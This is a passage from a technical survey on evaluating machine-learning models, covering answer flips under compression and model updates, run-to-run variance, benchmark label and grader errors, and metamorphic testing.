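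The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a question with four options, a right answer can become wrong in three ways, but a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to its first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on the MMLU knowledge test, this gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantization changes the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small gap, and those answers are more often wrong to begin with.

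One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right and 400 wrong answers would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain 18 right answers. Its accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third of the changed wrong answers usually become right, which brings the net change closer to zero.

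Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. However, developers usually want a compressed model to behave like the original. The models with many flips also did significantly worse than the originals in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three more recent models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about facts of varying popularity, even mild compression, which seemed to do little damage by standard measures, turned 22% to 35% of the previously right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B started with an accuracy of 26%, so this is about 6% to 9% of all questions. When a pruning method removed 5% of the layers, the model lost 19% of its right answers about rare facts but 38% to 40% of those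 about more popular ones. This pattern was less consistent on a second benchmark.

The compressed models' confidence scores often did not clearly show which answers had become wrong. Wu and colleagues adjusted the scores to match the actual share of right answers. Even so, under mild to moderate compression, median confidence in the newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6, well above the average expected from a calibrated model that gets roughly a quarter of the questions right.

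### Updated models

Users of a hosted model may get a new version without asking for it. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. The models labeled 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts.

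Across all updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, at least one prediction still regressed. A single regression among 1,000 comments is enough for a case to count, so this figure can make the problem look worse than it is. For example, one update raised accuracy on the comments by 7.7 percentage points with one prompt, while 1.8% of the previously right predictions became wrong.

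The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Between two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub dataset but accounted for 90% of its regressions.

Ma and colleagues conclude that treating every item as a separate regression test is unworkable because too many would fail after each update. They recommend testing slices of the data, such as toxic comments about code, where a test fails if accuracy on the slice drops by more than a set amount. This helps developers see where a model got worse, but a slice's score is still an average, with the limits described in the previous section.

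Negative flips still occur in newer models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the update of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model chose the blue whale, the correct option, and the new one chose the howler monkey. Across five updates tested on the programming benchmark MBPP, the old models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new models failed on 17 to 40 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

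A small amount of extra training can also change which items a model gets right while barely changing its overall score. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) further trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical examples. On four unrelated tasks, the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of items and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

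### The same model run twice

Some results change even when the model and settings stay the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports rerunning 6,596 mathematics prompts on four models with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Results can vary much more on longer tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.94 points out of 100.

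*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of particle-physics software tasks, shows the same contrast for ten model installations. The average scores of five runs had a standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of the 280 model-task combinations changed between pass and fail at least once.

Developers therefore need to know how many results change when they rerun the same prompt on the same model before they blame a new prompt or model. Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following items, and one result changed. Revising a different prompt changed ten results on the same items. This suggests that most of the ten changes came from the revision, though one repeat is a small sample. Ma and colleagues ran each of their inputs 20 times with some randomness switched on. In 63.8% of regressions, the model had given the same label all 20 times, so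 these were not borderline cases that changed by chance.

### Success rates on single inputs

Let p(x) be the share of repeated runs in which a model's output for the input x is correct. The average of p(x) over all inputs is the model's expected accuracy. The chance of passing k independent runs on x is p(x)ᵏ, and pass^k is the average of this chance over all inputs. The chance that one of two independent runs on x passes and the other fails is 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), because either run can be the one that passes.

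The previous section contrasted a model that errs at random with one that always errs on the same inputs. With an expected accuracy of 80%, two such models compare as follows:

| | p(x) = 0.8 everywhere | p(x) = 1 on 80% of inputs, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 80% | 80% |
| Inputs passed five times out of five | 33% | 80% |
| Inputs passed at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
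| Results that differ between two runs | 32% | 0% |

The second model is better for a job that runs unattended on inputs it can handle. The first is better if the user can retry and a reliable oracle can check each output.

Real models differ in the same way. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results from eight runs of each model on auditing tasks. The last column below uses the fact that the average of 2p(x)(1 − p(x)) equals twice the difference between pass^1 and pass^2.

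| Model | Passed in one run | Passed in all eight runs | Results that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | about 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | about 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | about 12% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash get almost equal scores on a single run. Over repeated runs, however, Gemini passes some tasks every time, while Kimi passes almost none of them every time.

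A model's consistency also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra varies a lot on the auditing tasks, but in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning with data, its success barely depended on the number of attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on the share of tasks passed all 20 times, at 46.9%.

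An oracle's verdict covers only one run, so it is weak evidence about p(x). A failed test may come from an input that always fails or from one that fails once in a hundred runs. Huo and colleagues call for "distributional assertions", which set a condition on repeated runs instead of a single output, such as at least 19 correct outputs out of 20. Such a test can give the wrong result by chance even if the oracle judges every output correctly. An input with p(x) = 0.95 would fail the 19-out-of-20 test 26% of the time, and an input with p(x) = 0.8 would pass it 7% of the time.

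### How many runs are enough

Estimating p(x) for one input takes many runs. If the true value is about 0.8, about 60 runs are needed to estimate it within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 250 to estimate it within 5. Five passes out of five are still compatible with a p(x) as low as 0.55, by the same reasoning as for a clean test run.

Rare failures are easy to miss in a few runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) uses 100 runs per prompt to look for unsafe answers, and concludes that three or fewer are too few to judge reliability. An input that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time.

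Averages such as pass^k need fewer runs per input, because errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out. If an input succeeds in c out of n runs, the unbiased estimate of p(x)ᵏ is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate for k = 2 is 6/10. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark for questions about medical records, averages this estimate over 2,016 questions with only four runs each.

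However, extra runs can't always replace extra inputs. With m independent inputs and n runs on each, the variance of the average score is (V + W/n)/m, where V is the variance of p(x) between inputs and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). For the model with p(x) = 0.8 everywhere, V is zero, so repeating the same inputs improves precision as much as adding new ones. Repeats add no precision for the model that always or never succeeds on a given input, because W is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses these sources of uncertainty in more detail and notes that the results apply to real use only as far as the benchmark resembles it.

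### Making use of disagreement

Disagreement between models can also help to correct them. In the 100-point example of Marx and colleagues, each of the four linear classifiers is only 75% accurate, but on each point, three of the four are right, so a majority vote is right on all 100. No single linear classifier could achieve this.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove a more general result about models that predict probabilities. Suppose one model gives a group of patients an average cancer risk of 80% and another gives them 40%. If 45% of the group turn out to have cancer, the first model's average is 35 percentage points too high. Lowering its predictions for the group by that amount makes it more accurate.

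To find such a group, Roth and colleagues take all inputs on which the two predictions differ by more than ε, and split them according to which model's prediction is higher. If these inputs make up a share α of the total, at least one part has a share of α/2 or more. Within that part, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the actual outcome rate. Correcting it lowers that model's mean squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so repeating this eventually produces two models that nearly agree on nearly all inputs. The method needs enough labelled data to measure how often the outcome occurs in each group.

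This seems to conflict with the predictive multiplicity that Marx and colleagues found. Roth and colleagues explain that Marx's group considered only linear classifiers, whereas a corrected model may take any form. Two models can also nearly agree on probabilities and still make different decisions. For example, predictions of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

Agreement also does not show that the models are right. Roth and colleagues promise only agreement because, as the previous section explained, a single outcome per input is not enough to reveal that input's true probability.

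Roth and colleagues suggest referring the few people on whom the models still disagree to a panel of experts, or giving them the benefit of the doubt. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a similar idea with groups of two, five or ten medical-imaging networks. Each group gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and otherwise left the image to a human expert. This generally made the diagnoses more accurate and less dependent on the choice of networks, but left some images undecided. It also did not catch errors that all the networks shared. Every network gave the same wrong diagnosis for some chest X-rays, so the groups gave that diagnosis without a warning.

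Item-by-item feedback doesn't always improve a model. Mitra and Mahmud ran the hearsay task ten times, and in five of those runs they gave GPT-5 a report of which items its last revision had fixed or broken. The report reduced churn on the working items from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy fell by more than five percentage points on average with or without it.

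## Labelled answers as the oracle, and errors in the labels

To count recoveries and regressions, developers need a verdict on every output. They usually have a program compare the output with a stored answer, or label, which works only for inputs that have one. An error in the label or the comparison can make the verdict wrong.

### From a stored answer to a verdict

For a multiple-choice question, the program only has to check whether two letters are the same. Other answers need a grading rule, which might allow a numerical tolerance, simplify two formulas to test whether they are equal, or use a language model to check whether two sentences mean the same thing.

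A grading rule can fail even when the stored answer is right. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes 96 test questions about how much tax somebody owes, and its scorer should accept any amount within about 10% of the stored one. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the scorer deletes decimal points before it parses the number. In one case, the stored answer was $259,487, and the scorer rejected a model's answer of $259,487.13 because it parsed it as 25,948,713. When they kept the decimal point, acceptance rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with the same responses and stored answers.

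A label that is correct for an input may also become wrong when that input is altered. Liem and Panichella tested image classifiers that take only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a standard procedure crops each photo first. In one photo labelled "kneepad", the crop removed everything informative and left a white patch. The label was right for the full photo, but the classifiers received only the patch, and comparing their outputs with the label recorded a failure for all of them.

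### Why fail verdicts get less reliable as models improve

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 3% of the labels are wrong, and a model's true error rate is 2%. Suppose also that the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes.

- On the 970 items with correct labels, the model makes about 19 mistakes, and the test rightly records them as failures.
- On the 30 items with wrong labels, the model gives the right answer about 29 times, and the test records each of these right answers as a failure.

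The test therefore records about 49 failures, and about 60% of them are false alarms. For a label error rate w and a true model error rate e, the share of false alarms among recorded failures is about

w(1 − e) / [w(1 − e) + e(1 − w)].

With 3% wrong labels, this gives:

| True error rate of the model | Recorded accuracy | False alarms among recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.2% | 11% |
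| 10% | 87.6% | 22% |
| 3% | 94.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 95.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 96.5% | 86% |

Most of a weak model's test failures are real mistakes, but most of a strong model's failures come from wrong labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 97%, and a model could score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. Liem and Panichella say that, for safety-critical uses, an image classifier with 100% accuracy on ImageNet "should not exist at all", because it would treat ambiguous images as unambiguous.

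Pass verdicts are much more reliable in this example. At most one of the 951 or so passes is wrong, because a pass is wrong only when the model's output and the label contain the same error. Wrong passes become more common if the model has learned the same errors from its training labels.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Liem and Panichella looked for label errors by running four well-known classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each classifier had the labelled category among its top five guesses for more than 90% of the images. For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four did. The researchers reasoned that if the outputs of several good models differ from a label in the same way, the label may be wrong.

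They also measured how widely each classifier spread its probabilities over the categories. If all four spread them widely, the image may contain no clear object, as with the white patch. If all four predict the same wrong category, the image may show something more prominent than the labelled object. For example, every classifier predicted "baseball" with full confidence for an image labelled "bucket".

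Some of the thousand categories overlap. Liem and Panichella looked up the category names in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and found 11 pairs of synonyms, six pairs with the same name but different meanings, and two pairs in which one thing is part of the other. The classifiers answered "notebook" instead of "laptop" 114 times, and confused two categories both called "maillot", a tight-fitting garment, 102 times. A person still has to check such a list, which pairs "harp" with "harmonica", for example, because people sometimes call a harmonica a harp.

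Liem and Panichella did not count how many of the 2,269 labels were wrong. Guo (2026) did such a count in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using more classifiers and labels from annotators who had since re-examined the whole validation set. According to these annotators, 11.1% of the original labels name something that is not in the image. Guo found 1,892 images for which none of 66 classifiers gave the original label as its first choice. Of these, among the images the annotators could decide, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

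The share of wrong labels rises as the filter gets stricter. One ordinary classifier fails on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Each time the number of remaining images halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4.

Label errors cause trouble for hard benchmarks built by keeping the items that models fail. ImageNet-Hard contains images that one strong classifier got wrong in all 324 ways of cropping them. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the images in that half had no correct answer among the accepted ones. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects after classifiers had failed on them. One annotator, who saw no model output, found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. The human selection may explain the lower rate, but the classifiers used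 for filtering also chose among only 200 categories, which collects fewer label errors according to Guo's measurements.

### Wrong labels, bad questions and broken graders

A false alarm can have three causes. The stored answer may be wrong, the question may have no single right answer, or the grader may reject an answer equivalent to the stored one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, separated the first two causes in 15 older benchmarks, most simple enough for models to score above 90%. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers, removed bad questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

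Bad questions were far more common than wrong labels. Among 3,062 questions from the 14 text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues corrected 26 answers and removed 310 questions. One puzzle with a wrong label states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer was 2. One bad question, from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later. Another asks about a curve but leaves out its equations.

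The share of recorded errors that came from the benchmark varied widely:

| Benchmark | Recorded errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SingleEq (one-equation word problems) | 93% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 5% |

On SingleEq the models made almost no real mistakes, so nearly all their apparent errors were noise, as the formula predicts. The high-school mathematics questions were cleaner, and the models made more real mistakes on them.

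Developers often stop using a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, and blame the remaining failures on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues argue that this hides real faults. About half of the GSM8K failures were genuine model errors, and some of the failures on other benchmarks followed a pattern. For example, three models from 2024 named the first of two events in more than 85% of cases when asked which happened second.

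Broken graders were the main problem in a much harder subject. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do poorly. For four of them, the reviewers checked the questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, and decided whether the question or its stored answer, the grader, or the model was at fault:

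| Benchmark | Question or stored answer | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks draw on or resemble existing exercises and exams. Of the 152 cases from those three, four were errors by the model and 148 were errors in the benchmark or its grader. PHYBench grades a formula by how many edits would turn it into the stored answer. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the stored answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. UGPhysics had fewer grader errors, perhaps because a language model double-checked its rule-based grader.

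Two people separately reviewed 196 of the cases and chose the same cause 71% of the time. A third reviewer settled the rest. In most of the disputes, both reviewers blamed the benchmark and differed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault. In 22 of the 196 cases (11%), one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The reviewers had a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced both in the same direction.

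### What an audit can repair

Once auditors know the right answer, they can easily fix a wrong label by replacing it and re-scoring the existing responses. Xiao and Cai did this for a tax benchmark whose stored answers came from a program. The tax form requires zero when a certain subtraction gives a negative result, but the program kept the negative number. In one case the error turned a $703 debt into a $387 refund. Correcting the step changed 27 of the 300 stored answers.

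Auditors can repair a grader in the same way, without running any model again, if someone kept the full responses. Sometimes the fault occurs earlier, when the test collects the output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that stopped each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the test cut it off before it reached an answer. Letting it finish and then removing the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. This repair needed a new run because the old responses were empty.

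Repairing a faulty question also requires new responses, because adding the missing information changes the input. One physics question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though they give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist added the convention to the question. The reviewers repaired 29 of 30 faulty items on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, and 19 of 21 on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. They removed the faulty questions from the other four benchmarks.

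Some label errors cannot be corrected without further evidence. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a recorded series of actions breaks a written policy. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs in its stricter test set whose labels contradict each other. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of these items. The inputs do not show which labels to change, so an auditor can only set the items aside or look for information that the inputs leave out.

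Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics items with an earlier expert revision and disagreed with it on one, where they found that the expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Choosing which labels to check

Large benchmarks have too many items for experts to check them all, so auditors look for suspicious ones. One sign of a suspicious item is that strong models do worse on it than weak ones, as with the MMLU questions with negative correlations described earlier. Land and Bikel (2026) turned this sign into a statistical test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using results from 114 models on 20,986 items in seven benchmarks.

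Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability θ of each test-taker and the properties of each question. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model's answer matches the label is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The curve starts near c, the matching rate of very weak models, and approaches d, the matching rate of very strong ones. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models match it less often.

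Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the 874 items that d = 0 fitted better. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the flagged items had wrong labels or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding items with no single best answer, it judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong labels. But GPT-5.4 may share the other strong models' mistakes, which would make these figures too high. A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label, reached 91.5%.

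When Land and Bikel read the flagged items, they found three common sources of error. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule, such as counting a response as better because it meets a formatting requirement. Others copy items from older datasets, so errors in GSM8K reappear in newer benchmarks. Finally, some items have duplicate options or nearly equal responses, so no single label is defensible.

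Wrong labels can also help to show that a model has seen the benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel compared reward models, which score how good a response is, and found that one agreed with the suspicious labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels or closely related data, though agreement alone doesn't prove this.

Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions checked by experts, Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 items. Land and Bikel treated the six labels as correct and suggested that weak models had guessed while strong ones had made the same plausible mistake. Such a shared mistake produces the same pattern of results as a wrong label.

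Berriche and colleagues had much less success using disagreement to find label errors. They flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the label. An automated checker that searched for sources examined 998 of them, confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), and found 653 labels (65.4%) correct. Disagreement is good evidence against a label only when the models seldom make the same mistake, which may not be true of questions about specialised facts that change over time.

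### Wrong answers that pass

Audits that examine only failed tests can find false alarms but not misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the label, the test records a pass and nobody looks at the item. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their error counts lower bounds.

Removing faulty questions only from the failures also raises the score, even if no answer is re-graded. In the run that Ansari and colleagues used to select questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted an answer to 104 of 202 questions, or 51%. Removing the 86 faulty questions, all of them failures, leaves 104 of 116, or 90%. Across the four benchmarks where the reviewers checked only failures, they did not review the 252 questions with accepted answers.

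This selection can't explain the whole improvement. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed every question in the chosen set, regardless of the model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on CMT-Benchmark still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same grader and all but one of the original questions. Reviewing every question also gives a fault rate for each set, which was 60% for CMT-Benchmark and 38% for the 56 CritPt problems reviewed.

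Guo measured how much difference the passes make. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, adding the correct categories to the accepted answers while keeping the old labels raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then took the images that contained at least one correct category and accepted only those categories. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The classifier gained passes on 26% of the images it had failed, but this was almost cancelled in percentage points because it lost 13% of its former passes, where it had named something that was not in the image.

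Checking only the images that every classifier fails also misses most of the wrong labels. Guo's figures imply that the images all 66 classifiers failed contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. On every other mislabelled image, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label and was marked correct.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. Xiao and Cai examined a simulated office task in which an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader checked only the costs, so it gave full credit to replies that reversed every judgement about the budget. Faulty unit tests in coding benchmarks also pass incorrect code.

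Auditors can estimate how many passes are wrong by checking a random sample of them. If none in the sample are wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate of wrong passes.

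## Metamorphic relations: checking how outputs change together

A tester who has no label for an input can still check whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent. Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester doesn't know the sine of 1. Because sin(π − x) = sin x for every number x, the tester can run the program on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.1416, and compare the results. A correct program returns about 0.8415 both times. A program that treats its input as degrees instead of radians returns about 0.0175 and 0.0374, so the tester can detect the fault without knowing the correct value.

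Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Let f be the function that the program is supposed to compute. In the form that Terragni uses, the rule has an input relation Rᵢ and an output relation Rₒ, and the first implies the second:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). A relation can also link three or more inputs, and the outputs need not be equal. For example, if a traveller adds a price limit to a hotel search, the new results should be a subset of the old ones.

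### The procedure

A metamorphic test has four steps:

1. Choose a source input, for example at random or from an existing dataset.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input that satisfies the input relation.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Check whether the two outputs satisfy the output relation, allowing for rounding errors.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually set aside the tests a program passes, and suggested building new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly answers 6, but it has a fault that makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the right half. If 25 is in position 6, its neighbours, 18 and 40, must be in positions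 5 and 7, but the program fails to find either of them.

Here the tester could have checked the first answer by looking at the list. That is much harder for a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, because the tester would have to rule out every other route. Suppose the program finds that the shortest route from c to a passes through b and has a length of 34. The shortest distances it gives from c to b and from b to a must then add up to 34. If every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must also be 34. Chen and colleagues point out that this second relation doesn't apply to networks with one-way links, where a correct program could violate it.

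### What a violation or a pass proves

If a relation is necessary, two correct outputs always satisfy it, so a violation proves that at least one output is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Passing the test doesn't prove that either output is right. For example, a program that returns the square of the sine gives 0.7081 for both 1 and π − 1, so it passes with two wrong answers. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, would expose this fault, because a square is never negative.

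The same reasoning applies to a classifier. Suppose that a photo shows a cat, and that the tester darkens it slightly, so that the cat is still easy to recognise. The relation requires the classifier to give both photos the same label:

| Original photo | Darkened photo | Verdict | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | pass | none |
| dog | dog | pass | both |
| cat | dog | fail | the second |
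| dog | cat | fail | the first |
| dog | fox | fail | both |

A tester who doesn't know what the photo shows can't tell the first two rows apart, or the last three. Because both photos have the same correct label, a pass means the two equal outputs are either both right or both wrong.

A metamorphic relation is a partial oracle that checks a group of outputs together. Checking many groups can also give a lower limit on a model's error rate without any labels. If 10% of pairs violate a valid relation, at least one output in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all the outputs are wrong. The test gives no upper limit, because a classifier that answers "dog" for every photo never violates a relation that requires both photos in a pair to get the same label.

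These checks work only if the relation is valid. A handwritten 0 or 8 looks roughly the same upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. If a tester assumes that turning a digit upside down never changes its label, a classifier that correctly labels both the original 6 and the turned image will fail the test, which is a false alarm.

### Testing the code that trains a model

Testers can also use metamorphic testing to look for faults in the program that trains a model. The input is then the training data plus a new case, and the correct output is what the learning algorithm would return if the program implemented it correctly. That output may still be factually wrong if the training data was poor.

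Christian Murphy and Gail Kaiser of Columbia University worked on a program that ranked electrical devices by how likely they were to fail. Nobody knew the right ranking in advance. With two colleagues, they looked for relations that hold across many learning algorithms, in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). They arrived at six types. Murphy and Kaiser, in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*, illustrate them with a function that adds up a list of numbers. For the list 2, 3, 5, whose sum is 10, the six types give:

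| Type | Change to the input | Example | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | add a constant to every number | 3, 4, 6 | 13 |
| Multiplicative | multiply every number by a constant | 4, 6, 10 | 20 |
| Permutative | change the order | 3, 5, 2 | 10 |
| Invertive | reverse the order | 5, 3, 2 | 10 |
| Inclusive | add an element | 2, 3, 5, 4 | 14 |
| Exclusive | remove an element | 2, 3 | 5 |

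The output may change, as long as the tester can predict how. One of their machine-learning examples is a program that detects network attacks. It learns how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and raises an alert when a message has an unusual mix. Shuffling the bytes of a message doesn't alter the mix, so the program should raise an alert for both versions or for neither.

Because these tests need no labels, they can continue after release. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) proposed transforming inputs that users had just supplied and running the program again without the users noticing. Murphy and Kaiser later also attached relations to individual functions inside a program, which exposed faults they had missed when they checked only the program's final output.

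### A bug or an unsuitable algorithm

A correct program can also violate a relation if the algorithm doesn't behave as its users expect. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) separated these violations from those caused by faults in the code. They listed 11 relations that a user might expect of any classifier, then worked out which of them follow from the definitions of two algorithms, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes.

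A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples most similar to a new case and returns the most common label among them. In one of the 11 relations, the tester removes every training example of a class that the classifier did not choose, and the prediction must stay the same. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Suppose k is 7 and a patient's nearest neighbours are three people with flu, two with colds and two with allergies. The prediction is flu. If the tester removes everyone with a cold from the training data, the next two closest people become neighbours. If both have allergies, the prediction changes to allergy, by four votes to three.

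The code correctly implements the algorithm here, so a user who finds this behaviour unacceptable needs a different algorithm or different settings. With k = 1, for example, only the nearest neighbour votes, so removing other classes cannot change the result. Xie and colleagues found that six of the 11 relations are necessary for nearest neighbours whatever the value of k, and they treated eight as necessary for naive Bayes. Violating a necessary relation indicates a bug, while violating one of the others shows only that the program may surprise its users.

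They applied the relations to Weka, an open-source machine-learning package. Its nearest-neighbour program violated only relations that were not necessary. For instance, when several labels tied, it chose the one listed first, so reordering the labels could change the prediction.

Weka's naive Bayes program violated necessary relations too. This algorithm finds the most probable label by combining estimates of how common each label is and how typical the new case's features are for that label. One of the relations adds the same constant to every value of a feature, in the training data and in the new case. This shouldn't change the prediction, but Weka rounded the values to multiples of their average spacing. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the spacing is about 2.67, so Weka rounded 7 to 8. If the tester adds 1 to every value, they all round to the same multiples as before, so the rounded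 training data doesn't change. But if the new case has the value 6, the shift turns it into 7, and its rounded value jumps from 5.33 to 8, which can change the prediction.

Another violation is harder to classify. Weka added one to the count of every label, including labels that never occurred in the training data. With eight examples and six possible labels, a label with no examples got a probability of 1/14, or about 7%, and Weka sometimes predicted such a label. Adding one is a standard way to avoid probabilities of zero, and Weka did it by design, but Xie and colleagues counted it as a defect and suggested making it optional. Whether it is a bug depends on whether the specification is the textbook formula or Weka's own version.

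### Faulty programs with excellent scores

To measure how many faults the relations can catch, Xie and colleagues used a tool that makes small random changes to a program's code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. They tested each altered program with 300 random source inputs, using only relations that a correct program must satisfy under the chosen settings. The relations exposed 19 of 24 faulty nearest-neighbour programs and 20 of 26 faulty naive Bayes programs. Seven of the 11 programs they missed behaved exactly like the original in these tests. Excluding those seven, the relations caught about 90% of the faulty programs for each algorithm.

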